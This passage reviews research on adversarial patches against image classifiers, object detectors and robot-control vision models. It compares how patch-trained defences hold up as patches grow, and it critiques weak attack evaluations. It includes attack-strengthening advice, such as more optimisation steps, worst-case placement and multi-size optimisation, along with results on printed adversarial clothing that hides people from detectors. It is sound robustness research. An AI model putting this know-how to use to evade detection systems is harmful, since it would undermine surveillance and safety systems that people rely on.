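The number of classes is unlikely to explain why accuracy declines more gently for signs than for faces. More classes usually make a task harder, and the sign task has 16 classes while the face task has ten, so random guessing would also be right less often on signs.

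Covered facial features are a more plausible cause, but they probably don't explain most of the drop. Wu and colleagues show examples in which the attacker puts the training rectangle over the eyes or upper lip, and they remark that this makes the person harder even for a human to recognise. A patch over a quarter of the photograph could hide both eyes, but a patch over a fifth hides nearly as much. The 70×70 gradient model still recognised 92.2% of the faces with a fifth covered, so that patch can have lowered its accuracy by only about 7 points. For occlusion to explain the next 61 points, making the patch 12 pixels wider and taller would have to hide something decisive in more than half of the photographs, even though the patch is placed at random.

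Occlusion does matter at these sizes. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues tested ten classes of objects and found that a 96×96 block, 18% of a 224×224 image, could cover the whole object and make classification almost impossible. Their defence still had a certified accuracy of 50.7% against a patch of that size anywhere in the image. These were objects rather than faces, and the patch covered 18% of the image rather than 25%, but the result also suggests that many images remain recognisable with a hole of roughly this size. A grey-patch control on the face models would show how much accuracy they lose from occlusion alone.

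Some of the sign models' apparent resilience could reflect a less thorough attack. Wu and colleagues optimised each face patch on 27 images over 20 epochs (passes through those images) and each sign patch on 15 images over 5 epochs, with 100 iterations per image. If they ran all 100 iterations on every image in every epoch, each face patch received 54,000 updates and each sign patch 7,500.

Results on undefended models are consistent with this. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) trained a network to generate both the content and the position of a patch for each image. On the same two network designs, these image-specific patches succeeded on 94.3% of signs and 99.5% of faces when they covered 10% of the image. The universal patches of that size used by Wu and colleagues caused errors on about 41% of signs and 59% of faces, so they were less effective on both tasks, with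 the larger gap on signs.

Resolution could have a similar effect. A patch over a quarter of a face photograph gives the attacker 37,632 colour values to optimise, compared with 768 on a sign. With 49 times as many values, the attacker may find a pattern that fools the classifier on nearly every image once the patch reaches a certain size. But the face classifier is also a much deeper network that was trained on a large collection of faces before Wu and colleagues adapted it, so its steeper fall in accuracy can't be attributed to resolution alone.

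The number of classes and occlusion are therefore unlikely to be the main causes, but these data can't separate the effects of resolution, attack effort and network design. It would help to attack the sign models with as many images and epochs as the face models, and to retrain the face classifier on photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Both experiments would take fairly little compute.

### Later tests on patch-trained classifiers

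Later studies use harder datasets, but most don't test patches larger than those used in training. Li and Ji also used their generator for patch adversarial training on ImageNet, with 70×70 patches covering about 10% of the image. They compared the resulting model with Wu and colleagues' method using LaVAN, an earlier patch attack, with patches covering up to 5% of the image.

| Training | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
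|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Wu and colleagues' method, gradient search | 61.9% | 52.8% | 51.1% | 47.3% |
| Wu and colleagues' method, exhaustive search | 62.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| Li and Ji's method | 62.2% | 58.3% | 56.9% | 53.2% |

The patch-trained models lose accuracy gradually, but the largest test patch has only half the area of a training patch, so these results can't show whether accuracy drops suddenly above the training size. The undefended model's accuracy falls from 41.4% to 0.7% when the patch grows from 1% to 2% of the image, so a sudden drop can occur without patch training. The sudden drop in the face results is therefore not necessarily a side effect of training on one patch size. Patch training also reduced clean accuracy by about 14 points here, more than on faces or signs.

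Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020), in *Vax-a-Net*, tested patches up to the largest size used in training. They too trained a generator and a classifier against each other on ImageNet, but their generator made universal patches, each aimed at a chosen class, which they scaled at random to between 1 and 25% of the image. The table shows accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack in the harder of two test settings, apparently the one where the attacker optimises the patch on the defended network.

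| Network | Undefended, 10% | Undefended, 25% | Patch-trained, 10% | Patch-trained, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 4.1% | 0.6% | 41.0% | 14.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 6.8% | 1.4% | 51.3% | 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 9.3% | 2.3% | 60.7% | 35.0% |

Each trained network loses 26 to 28 points of accuracy as the patch grows from 10% to 25%, even though both sizes are within its training range. Large patches are harder to resist even for a model trained on them, so a fall in accuracy at large sizes doesn't by itself show that a model has failed to generalise beyond its training patches. Results at two sizes also can't show whether accuracy fell gradually or suddenly between them.

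Accuracy falls much less steeply in the easier setting, where the patch-trained VGG-19 scored 64.2% with 10% patches and 49.5% with 25% patches, a loss of about 15 points. A weaker attack can make a steep decline look mild, even with the same network and patch sizes.

Only one later study appears to test a patch-trained classifier above its training size. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, worked on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes. Their training patches measured 24×24 pixels, or 14% of the image. Optimising a universal patch from scratch at every training step would take too long, so the method keeps a store of 1,000 patches and improves them as the classifier changes:

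1. For each training image, draw five patches from the store and pick the one that gives the classifier the highest loss.
2. Improve that patch with five gradient steps towards the wrong class assigned to it.
3. Train the classifier on the image with the improved patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

At the training size, this model scored 59% on clean images and 53% under the worst of four universal attacks. An ordinary model fell from 55% to 2%. Adversarial training with image-specific patches, the approach closest to that of Wu and colleagues, reached 6% under attack. The face models of Wu and colleagues scored above 96% at their own training size, but they had an easier task, trained on patches optimised for 50 steps instead of five, and faced a less thorough attack. Metzen and colleagues ran their attack for 2,500 steps and repeated it with many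 settings and starting patterns.

They then varied the test size and report that their method beat all the others for patches smaller than 40×40 pixels. A 40×40 patch covers 39% of the image, 2.8 times the training area. None of the other adversarially trained models scored above 9% under the worst attack at 24×24, so the method could have lost most of its accuracy at 32×32 and still ranked first. The limit at 40×40 suggests that its advantage had disappeared by then, but the ranking doesn't show whether this happened gradually or suddenly.

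All the tests with patches larger than the training size, from 2019 and 2021, used universal patches. No published study appears to have tested a patch-trained classifier against larger image-specific patches. That experiment would answer the question most directly and would need only an existing trained model and a stronger attack.

### Transformers and robot-control models

Studies of vision transformers have also varied patch size, but apparently not for classifiers trained on adversarial patches. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) attacked vision transformers with patches from 8×8 to 16×16 pixels in the top-left corner of the image. Accuracy was higher with smaller patches, though even 8×8 patches reduced it significantly for some models. *Patch-Fool* (2022) instead increased the number of altered blocks, using models trained against noise over the whole image. With the same number of altered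 blocks, a small vision transformer was more vulnerable than a ResNet-18. Patch-trained transformers may therefore not show the same curves as the convolutional networks tested by Wu and colleagues.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) tested 127 classifiers with ready-made patches, all of them 50×50 pixels on a 224×224 image, or about 5% of its area. The results can be used to rank models at that size, but they can't show the patch size at which any model's accuracy would collapse.

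The most recent measurements of how patch size affects attacks are on vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and written instructions. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested patches covering 2, 4, 8 and 10% of the view in simulated tasks, and every model failed more often as the patch grew. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found a threshold in one such model, OpenVLA. Attacks had modest success with patches covering up to 1% of the image, but succeeded 77% of the time at 2% and 99% at 5%. Neither experiment isolates the effect of patch training, and failing at a robot task isn't the same as misclassifying an image.

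The OpenVLA experiment may help explain the face results. It repeated the attack with three random seeds, and the outcomes varied most when the patch covered 2 to 3% of the image, where success was rising fastest. At larger sizes, every attack succeeded, so the outcomes did not vary. If the face classifiers behave similarly, their widely scattered scores at 20% would be expected near a threshold, and retesting with new seeds could change which of the four looks best.

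## What happens to object detectors when the attack covers more of the object?

Larger patches hide more objects from detectors, and training on patches reduces the damage without preventing it. In tests on traffic signs, quadrupling the patch area raised the attack success rate from 5% to 54% against one patch-trained detector and from 39% to 82% against an ordinary detector of the same design. No one appears to have trained a detector on patches of one stated size and published its accuracy against a series of larger ones, as Wu and colleagues did for face and sign recognition.

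### How a patch hides an object

A detector scores many overlapping candidate boxes and discards those that score below a cut-off. To hide a person, the attacker must make the detector discard every box that would count as a correct detection. Under AP50, a box around the upper 60% of a person still counts, so a patch on the stomach must also suppress boxes around the head and chest. Thys and colleagues' 2019 attack does this by minimising the highest detection score in each image.

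A larger patch covers more of the head, limbs and outline that a detector could use to recognize the person, and it overlaps more of the candidate boxes. Liu, Levine and colleagues also note in *Segment and Complete* (2022) that detectors use the surrounding scene as evidence, so a patch can disrupt the detection of objects some distance away.

Most studies of person detectors scale the patch to each person's bounding box, which matches what happens physically. As someone wearing a printed patch walks away from the camera, the patch and the box shrink together, so the patch covers the same share of the box. To cover a larger share, the attacker has to wear a larger patch.

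### Enlarging the patch against feature-norm clipping

Zhang and colleagues measured how patch size affects feature-norm clipping, a defence that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2021 and that involves no training on patches. A convolutional network represents each region of an image as a list of numbers called a feature vector, and regions containing an adversarial patch tend to have vectors with unusually large magnitudes, or norms. Clipping caps the norm of every vector and has no setting for patch size.

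Zhang and colleagues added this defence to Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. They tested it on photographs of people from the Inria dataset, using universal patches with edges 1.0 to 1.5 times the usual length. These patches cover about 10% to 22.5% of a standing person's bounding box.

Zhang and colleagues found that, at the usual patch size, the defended detector kept an AP50 of at least 53.0% against every type of patch they tried, compared with 37.3% for the undefended detector. Its AP50 against adaptive patches fell quickly as the patches grew. At 1.5 times the usual edge length, they found no significant difference between the defended detector facing adaptive patches and the undefended one. Patches optimised on the undefended detector were much less effective, and AP50 against them stayed above 60% at every size.

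The non-adaptive patches also serve as a control for occlusion, because they hide the same amount of each person as the adaptive ones. The defended detector still scored over 60% with the largest non-adaptive patches, which cover a fifth of the box, so most of the collapse under adaptive patches must come from their content rather than from occlusion.

Feature-norm clipping isn't trained on patches, so it can't have specialised to one patch size. A defence can therefore lose its advantage against larger patches for other reasons. One possible reason, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test, is that clipping limits the strength of each feature vector but not how many vectors the patch controls. The same decline in a patch-trained detector wouldn't by itself prove that the detector had learned to resist only patches of the size used in training.

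### Traffic signs at three patch sizes

Two studies tested adversarially trained detectors at three patch sizes each. Both predate the paper by Zhang and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, no earlier study had measured how much more effective larger patches are, particularly against defended models. The more informative of the two is *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. It renders a patch on each sign to match that sign's angle and lighting.

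The detectors trained on patches were Faster R-CNN, YOLOF (which finds and classifies objects in a single pass) and DINO (which is based on a transformer). Each training patch was optimised for one image in five steps and placed at a random location. The main test used one universal patch for each class of sign, optimised on the detector under attack. An attack succeeds if the patch makes the detector miss or misclassify a sign that it found without the patch.

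Hingun and colleagues give patch sizes in inches, but the appendix to *REAP* lists a typical size for each class of sign, so the patch sizes can be converted to fractions of the sign's surface. On an octagonal stop sign 915 mm wide, the three sizes cover about 9%, 19% and 37% of the surface. The table shows attack success rates averaged over 11 classes of sign.

| Detector | One 10×10 inch patch | One 10×20 inch patch | Two 10×20 inch patches |
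|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, undefended | 39.2% | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, patch-trained | 5.1% | 23.5% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, undefended | 38.9% | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| YOLOF, patch-trained | 12.7% | 34.7% | 64.3% |
| DINO, undefended | 28.0% | 38.4% | 83.5% |
| DINO, patch-trained | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% |

The patch-trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF become much more vulnerable as patches grow, but they keep most of their advantage over the undefended versions. Faster R-CNN's lead is 34 points with the smallest patch and 28 points with the two largest. YOLOF's lead falls from 26 to 22 points. By contrast, feature-norm clipping loses its advantage by the time patches cover about a fifth of the box.

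These results don't show how the detectors cope with patches larger than those used in training, because the description of the training gives no patch size. Hingun and colleagues say that adversarial training, unlike other defences, makes no assumption about the size or number of patches. The finished detector needs no size setting, whereas PatchCleanser does, but the detector's resistance may still depend on the size of the training patches. The last column also adds a second patch, so it doesn't isolate the effect of area.

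The attack was also not the strongest possible. At 10×10 inches, making the patches image-specific raised the success rate against the patch-trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. Hingun and colleagues report this stronger attack only for that size, the smallest.

Breaking the results down by class gives another comparison of patch coverage, because the benchmark has rectangular signs of three sizes and the same 10×10 inch patch covers a larger share of a small sign than of a large one.

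| Rectangular sign | Share covered | Undefended Faster R-CNN | Patch-trained Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 915×1220 mm | 6% | 10.2% | 4.9% |
| 762×915 mm | 9% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| 458×610 mm | 23% | 62.0% | 14.3% |

The attack succeeds more often when the patch covers more of the sign, but its success rate rises less steeply against the patch-trained detector. However, the sign classes differ in what they show as well as in size, and the listed dimensions are only typical values. Coverage also leaves a lot of the difference in success rates unexplained. The patch covers 9–10% of the medium rectangle, the octagon and the upside-down triangle, but its success rates against the undefended detector are 34.0%, 27.7% and 3.8% respectively.

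The way the tester renders the patch can change the conclusion. Hingun and colleagues repeated the tests on synthetic signs, which they pasted onto street scenes without matching the lighting. With the smallest patch, the attack succeeded against 43.9% of signs for the patch-trained Faster R-CNN and 73.1% for the undefended one. With the two largest patches, it succeeded against 98.8% for the patch-trained detector and 99.6% for the undefended one. The benefit of patch training shrank from 29 percentage points to less than one, although the detectors and patch sizes were the same as in the realistic test.

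Hingun and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests overestimate the threat. In a separate test on the realistic benchmark, leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Their realistic results are probably the better guide to what a printed patch would do. But if a defence fails against a patch at full brightness and contrast, an attacker might exploit that weakness with a brighter material or a screen.

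### Patches at random places in the image

Liu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead images). They placed one image-specific square patch at a random position in each image and optimised it for 200 steps. The patch had a constant size in pixels, so the share of an object it covered varied widely, and it often covered no object. The table shows AP50 averaged over object classes.

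| Images and detector | No patch | 50×50 | 75×75 | 100×100 | 125×125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, undefended | 49.0% | not tested | 19.8% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| COCO, adversarially trained | 40.2% | not tested | 23.5% | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| xView, undefended | 27.2% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 5.3% | not tested |
| xView, adversarially trained | 22.2% | 12.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% | not tested |

The adversarially trained detectors lose accuracy gradually as the patch grows, but the training gave them little protection to begin with. On COCO, it adds about 4 points at every patch size and lowers accuracy on clean images by almost 9 points. On xView, it adds 3.7 points against the smallest patch and less than 2 against the larger ones.

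If Liu and colleagues trained the COCO detector on patches of a single size, at least two of the three test sizes must differ from it. A detector specialised to its training size should have a clear advantage at that size and a smaller one elsewhere. On COCO the advantage is nearly the same at all three sizes, so there is no sign of specialisation, although a difference would be hard to see when training helps so little. The training budget may be the main problem. Liu and colleagues stopped after ten epochs because each one took 32 hours on ten graphics processors.

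The COCO detector also didn't resist printed patches. *Segment and Complete* reports that attacks in APRICOT, a dataset of photographs of physical patches, achieved their chosen class slightly more often against this detector than against an undefended one, where the rate was 7.97%. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences between COCO and APRICOT may be responsible.

### When the patch becomes a clue

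In *REAP*, the patch-trained DINO performed better with adversarial patches than without them. On the version of the benchmark with 100 sign classes, its mean average precision was 74.2% without patches, 80.6% with the smallest patch and 77.8% with the two largest. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to some adversarial patches. Because image-specific patches of the smallest size succeeded on only 2.7% of signs, they tentatively conclude that the detector is robust, but they call for further research before anyone relies on this.

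In *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021) had found a similar effect in person detection. They fine-tuned YOLOv3, a fast single-pass detector, on the Inria photographs with an image-specific patch on every person. Each patch's width was 80% of the shorter side of the person's box. On a box twice as tall as it is wide, this covers 32% of the area, more than the largest patch in the feature-norm clipping test.

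The trained detector had an average precision of 88.9% on clean images and 95.4% on images with patches of random noise. Chiang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat a patch as evidence of a person, because every person in its adversarial training images wore one. Another detector, which they trained with 80 optimisation steps per patch instead of 30, was better at finding people wearing adversarial patches than people without patches, scoring 97.6% under a 100-step attack and 84.0% on clean images.

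This shortcut makes results at other patch sizes difficult to predict. A larger patch might be a clearer sign of a person, or it might no longer look like the patches the detector had learned. Chiang and colleagues varied the strength of the attack on this detector by changing the number of steps, but they didn't test other patch sizes. Average precision for the version trained with 30 steps fell from 90.1% against 10-step patches to 77.8% at 30 steps and 48.6% at 100 steps. On COCO, where they used 80×80-pixel patches at random positions, they also varied only the number of steps.

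### Finding the patch and blanking it out

Some defences use adversarial training to locate the patch and then remove it from the image. Chiang and colleagues put a masking network in front of YOLOv3 and trained it to blank out adversarial pixels. In the Inria experiments, they also continued to train the detector. These experiments most closely match the question of unseen patch sizes, because they trained the combined system at one stated size and tested it on one larger and one smaller size, using 50 optimisation steps per patch.

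| Test patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 88.6% |
| 12.5% larger | 82.3% |
| 50% smaller | 82.5% |
| Moved to the bottom of the box | 81.7% |
| Twice as long as wide | 81.0% |

Making the patch 12.5% larger than in training lowers the detector's score by 6 points. If the 12.5% refers to the edge, the patch grew from 80% to 90% of the person's width, and its area grew by 27%. The drop is modest, but the test didn't include any larger patches. Every other tested departure from the training patches, including making them smaller, lowers the score by about as much.

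The drop for smaller patches shows that the test at the training size was too weak. If the smaller patches lay within the area of the larger ones, an attacker with training-size patches could have achieved the same result, so the true worst-case score at the training size is at most 82.5%. The reported 88.6% is probably too high because 50 steps of optimisation missed stronger patches that the attacker could have used. This overestimate may account for some of the apparent loss at the larger size.

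Liu and colleagues' own defence, also called Segment and Complete, uses a separate network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. They first trained this network on images with 100×100 patches. Under adaptive attack on COCO, the full defence had a mean AP50 of 44.0% with 100×100 patches and 39.2% with 125×125 patches. The 56% increase in patch area therefore lowered its AP50 by about 5 points. The undefended detector's AP50 fell by a similar amount, but from a far lower starting point.

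However, the defence also used some information about the larger size. After the network marks the suspicious pixels, another step fills in complete squares from a list of possible patch sizes, which ends at 125×125 on COCO. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, AP50 fell by a similar amount between the same two sizes, from 40.5% to 36.6%. The list therefore doesn't explain why the decline was gentle, but no test used a patch larger than the largest size on the list.

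Ad-YOLO (Ji et al., 2021) adds a "patch" class to a YOLO detector so that it looks for patches as well as people. Zheng, Sun and colleagues included it in a benchmark of 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025). According to the paper's supplement, they turned its patch detections into masks and erased the marked pixels, as they did for the other defences of this type. Ad-YOLO raised average AP50 for people from 30.7% to 63.1% across 11 detectors.

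Zheng and colleagues varied patch size for nine defences, including Ad-YOLO, and found that larger patches were easier to locate but that the detectors found fewer people afterwards. They don't relate the test sizes to the size of Ad-YOLO's training patches, so their results can't show whether Ad-YOLO performs worse on patches larger than those it was trained on.

Occlusion offers a simple explanation for the opposite trends. Removing a patch also removes the part of the person it covered, so blacking out a large rectangle may leave too little to recognise, even if the patch was detected perfectly. A detector that can ignore a patch without blanking it out doesn't lose the extra area that a mask larger than the patch would cover, but it still has to recognise the person from the parts left visible.

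### Do adversarial clothes count as a larger patch?

Zhang and colleagues then tested nine defences against adversarial textures covering a shirt and trousers. They optimised each texture on a three-dimensional model of a person, rendered from different angles in front of photographic backgrounds. One defence was an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, but it was trained on ℓ∞ perturbations with a bound of 4/255 rather than on patches. Its results therefore can't show how a detector trained on small patches performs against a larger one. Li and colleagues' PBCAT does use patches in training.

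| Texture on the clothes | Undefended, AP50 | ℓ∞-trained, AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| Made for the undefended detector | 0.03% | 62.7% |
| Made for the ℓ∞-trained detector | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Made jointly for three detectors | 0.2% | 11.1% |

Random clothes barely affect either detector, so covering the body with an unfamiliar pattern isn't enough to hide a person. For the ℓ∞-trained detector, the difference between 62.7% and 6.0% comes from optimising the texture on the defended detector itself rather than from area, since both textures cover the same clothes. Results were similar for FCOS, a single-pass detector, whose ℓ∞-trained version had an AP50 of 5.2% under adaptive attack.

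Most of the other defences failed even without an adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues tested seven of them with the texture made for the undefended Faster R-CNN, which reduced the AP50 of all seven to 5.3% or less. One of the seven, the Universal Defensive Frame, comes closer to patch adversarial training because its developers optimised a protective border for the image against an attacking patch, but its AP50 was 1.5%. Segment and Complete scored 0.4%. Its AP50 was only 48.5% when the clothes had a random pattern, perhaps because it mistook harmless clothing for a patch and erased it.

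When printed on real clothes, the texture made for the undefended detector hid the wearer from the ℓ∞-trained detector in 5.5% of video frames. The texture made for the ℓ∞-trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.6% of frames. The jointly optimised texture hid the wearer in 64.8–98.4% of frames across all nine defences.

Zhang and colleagues present clothing as a natural-looking equivalent of an enlarged patch. The comparison describes the threat reasonably well, since both let the attacker cover more of the person. A defence that holds only against a small square on the chest offers little protection if the attacker can wear a whole outfit. But the clothing test differs from the patch-size test in several ways, any of which could affect the result.

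A full outfit differs from a square patch in shape. The square leaves the arms, legs and most of the body's outline visible, whereas the outfit follows that outline and covers almost everything except the head, hands and feet. If the detector depends heavily on the limbs and outline, as it may, an outfit would do more damage than a square of equal area. Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the bounding box the clothes cover, so their AP50 can't be plotted on the same curve as the results for square patches.

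Clothes also differ from the flat pattern used in the patch-size test because they curve around the body and show a different part of the texture from each angle. In the physical test with the jointly optimised texture, the attack succeeded in over 80% of front views against every defence tested. Most defences did best when the wearer stood side-on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because less of the pattern is visible from the side. That would fit an effect of size, but the person's silhouette also changes.

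Another difference is that the patch-size test pasted squares onto photographs of many people, while the digital clothing test rendered a computer model of a person. Jedi, a defence that looks for unusually complex regions, had the highest AP50 of the nine defences against the jointly optimised texture in the digital test, at 17.2%. On printed clothes it ranked fifth, with an attack success rate of 87.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its good digital score to unrealistic rendering. The physical test involved only two wearers, both 178 to 188 cm tall.

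The clothing results show that a detector that resists small patches may not resist a large texture, but they don't measure how accuracy depends on area. To measure that, researchers could optimise separate textures for a chest panel, a whole shirt, and a shirt with trousers, while keeping the detector, person and renderer the same. If the detector had been trained on patches no larger than the chest panel, the experiment would also show how well that training carries over to larger attacks.

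## How far can the measured curves be trusted?

Accuracy under attack depends on how hard the tester searched for an effective patch, as well as on the patch's size. Using only 8×8 patches, Rao and colleagues raised the error of one patch-trained classifier from 16.4% to 57.2% by giving the attack more optimisation steps. This 41-point drop in accuracy is about as large as the drop in Wu and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers between no patch and a patch covering a quarter of the image.

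### One patch size, different amounts of effort

Rao and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers with 25 optimisation steps per patch and attacked them on 1,000 test images. The table shows robust test error against patches at random positions. Each attack had three random starting points, except those in the last column, which had 30.

| Training patches | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 starts |
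|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random noise | 54.7% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| Adversarial, one fixed position | 31.2% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 63.8% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial, random positions | 16.4% | 16.8% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

In the last row, error rises by less than 2 points between 10 and 100 steps, then more than triples by 1,000 steps. It rises 19 points between 500 and 1,000, so a longer attack would probably do more damage. A tester who doubled the steps from 25 to 50 would see a change of 0.1 points and might wrongly conclude that the attack had converged. One plausible reason for the early plateau is that the model had learned to resist the patterns that 25 steps can find.

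Extra starting points also help. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of fooling the classifier on every image, three attempts would succeed on 9% of images and 33 attempts on 63%. But the last two columns use the same total number of steps per image, and three long runs were far more effective than 30 short ones against the last model. The short runs did slightly better against the model trained on random noise, so a thorough test needs both.

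An attack with few steps and starts can also hide differences between models. The most robust model in the main comparison had trained on patches that moved towards the worst location. Against a location-searching attack with 50 steps and three starts, its error was 24.4%, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on randomly placed patches. Under the full evaluation, which combined three starts of 1,000 steps with 30 starts of 100, the errors rose to 45.1% and 63.3%. The number of steps used in training matters too. When Rao and colleagues used 50 steps instead of 25 to make the randomly placed training patches, that model's error under the full attack fell from 63.3% to 35.7%.

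The size of an attack's optimisation steps can matter as much as their number. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned the vision network of a simulated robot to resist a published patch attack. On a task of moving a can into a bin, the patch reduced the undefended robot's success rate from 98.5% to 17.5%, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.5%, recovering 44% of the loss. When Jiang optimised a new patch with larger steps, the undefended robot succeeded 2.5% of the time and the fine-tuned one 9.5%, so fine-tuning recovered only 7.3% of the loss. Fine-tuning had reduced the gradients to about a tenth of their former size, but the attack uses only the sign of each gradient, so it still moved every pixel by a full step.

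Jiang recommends calibrating an attack before judging a defence, by increasing the attack's effort until the undefended system's performance stops falling. The CIFAR-10 results show why testers should repeat this on the defended model. After 50 steps, the ordinary classifier is wrong on almost every image, but the attack has barely begun to work on the model trained with patches at random positions.

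### How a weak attack changes the shape of a curve

Let $R(s)$ be the true worst-case accuracy at patch width $s$, and let $g(s)$ be the share of images for which a successful patch exists but the attack missed it. Measured accuracy is then $\hat{R}(s) = R(s) + g(s)$, and the measured drop between a width $s$ and a larger width $t$ is

$$\hat{R}(s) - \hat{R}(t) = \big[R(s) - R(t)\big] - \big[g(t) - g(s)\big]$$

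If the attack misses more vulnerable images at the larger patch size, measured accuracy falls less than true accuracy. Suppose that true accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, and that the vulnerable images the attack misses make up 5% of the test set at the smaller size and 30% at the larger one. Measured accuracy then falls from 65% to 50%, a loss of 15 points instead of 40.

The measured decline in accuracy could easily be too shallow if the tester uses the same number of attack steps for every patch size, because doubling a patch's width quadruples the number of pixel values to optimise. The decline could also be too steep. More patterns may work when the patch is large, so a short attack might find one easily at the larger size but miss the few that work at the smaller size. No published study appears to have measured how far attacks fall short of the strongest possible patch at several sizes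 on a patch-trained model.

Low measured accuracy is therefore more trustworthy than high measured accuracy. We know that Wu and colleagues' face classifiers are vulnerable to patches over 25% of the image because the attack found patterns that fool them. Their near-perfect accuracy at 10 and 15% is less certain, and so is the traffic-sign classifiers' accuracy of about 50% or more at 25%.

### The protected centre

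Rao and colleagues varied patch size only against the ordinary classifier. They tested their patch-trained models only at 8×8, which gives one point on each model's curve. Their set-up also couldn't test the 20–25% range in which the face classifiers failed, because patches must avoid the central 10×10 pixels and so can't exceed 11×11 (11.8% of the image).

On a set of German traffic signs, the attack was slightly less successful at 11×11 than at a smaller size. Rao and colleagues suggest that this is because a large patch has less room to move. But the true worst-case error can't have fallen. Any smaller square that avoids the centre lies inside one of the four 11-pixel-wide strips along the image's edges, and an 11×11 square in the same strip can cover it. The nesting argument therefore still applies, so the search must have missed 11×11 patches that work.

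The protected centre probably made the search harder. A patch $s$ pixels wide has $33 - s$ possible positions in each direction, and $9 + s$ of these overlap the central rows or columns. The number of allowed positions is therefore

$$(33 - s)^2 - (9 + s)^2 = 84\,(12 - s)$$

This gives 336 positions for an 8×8 patch but only 84 for an 11×11 patch, which can only slide along the edges. The search also leaves the patch in place if the most damaging direction leads into the centre, even if sliding sideways would have helped. This will happen more often with a large patch. Starting the 11×11 search from the best smaller patch, with the surrounding pixels left at their original values, would have prevented the dip.

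### Where the patch goes

On the same traffic signs, the ordinary classifier had an error of only 12.5% with an 8×8 patch at one position near the top-left corner, but 95.4% with patches at random positions and many starts. A model trained on patches at the corner position had an error of 3.0% when Rao and colleagues attacked it there and 93.9% when they searched for the best location. A test that varied the patch's size but kept it in the training position would have missed almost all of this weakness.

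Patch location can also change how steep a curve looks. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, resized ready-made universal patches and pasted them at every second pixel across ImageNet photographs. The attack success rates of a patch targeting the class "plate" against an ordinary ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Placement | 25×25 pixels (1.2% of image) | 50×50 pixels (5%) |
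|---|---|---|
| Random | 19% | 39% |
| Worst position for each image | 79% | 84% |

Making the patch four times as large doubled the success rate at random positions but added only 5 percentage points at the worst ones. Even a 10×10 patch, which covers 0.2% of the image, succeeded in at least one position on 69% of images. The exact figures need some caution because Kimhi and colleagues describe a sweep of 1.5 million combinations (50,000 images, ten patches and three sizes) but report only about 110 million forward passes, enough for about 11,000 combinations at this density of positions.

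Even an attacker who optimises the patch for a specific position can choose the wrong position. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes a test that optimised a patch at every possible position on small greyscale images. On images where a 6×6 patch could succeed at all, it succeeded at 41 positions on average. A 28×28 image, the standard size in datasets of this kind, has 529 possible positions for a 6×6 patch, so an attacker who picked one at random would succeed about 8% of the time on those vulnerable images.

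### Optimising at one size and attacking at another

Testers can optimise a new patch for each size or resize an existing one. *Area is all you need* (Niederhut, 2023) describes a small physical experiment that tested combinations of optimised and printed size against YOLOv2, an early single-pass detector. Niederhut optimised one pattern at 30% of the size of a person's bounding box and another at 20%, printed each on two T-shirts, at about 35×25 cm and 25×19 cm, and filmed one person wearing them. The success rate is the share of about 200 video frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

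| Pattern | Printed small | Printed large |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised at the larger size | 22% | 43% |
| Optimised at the smaller size | 2% | 0% |

Niederhut calls the first pattern "standard" and the second "optimised", and these labels are easy to misread. The 2% figure is for the pattern that was both optimised and printed small.

These four results support three different conclusions about the effect of size. Enlarging a pattern optimised at the small size lowers success from 2% to 0%, which might suggest that the detector resists larger patches. Optimising separately for each size gives a rise from 2% to 43%, and shrinking the larger pattern gives a rise from 22% to 43%. The last comparison is probably closest to the truth, because the shrunken pattern shows that a small print can achieve far more than 2%. Niederhut suggests that useful gradients may be hard to find for very small patches.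 Testers should therefore optimise at every size, try the patches from the other sizes too, and keep whichever works best.

The experiment used one wearer and one location, so it can't establish how large these effects usually are. But *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) reports the same asymmetry, with patches optimised at large scales more likely to work at small scales than the reverse.

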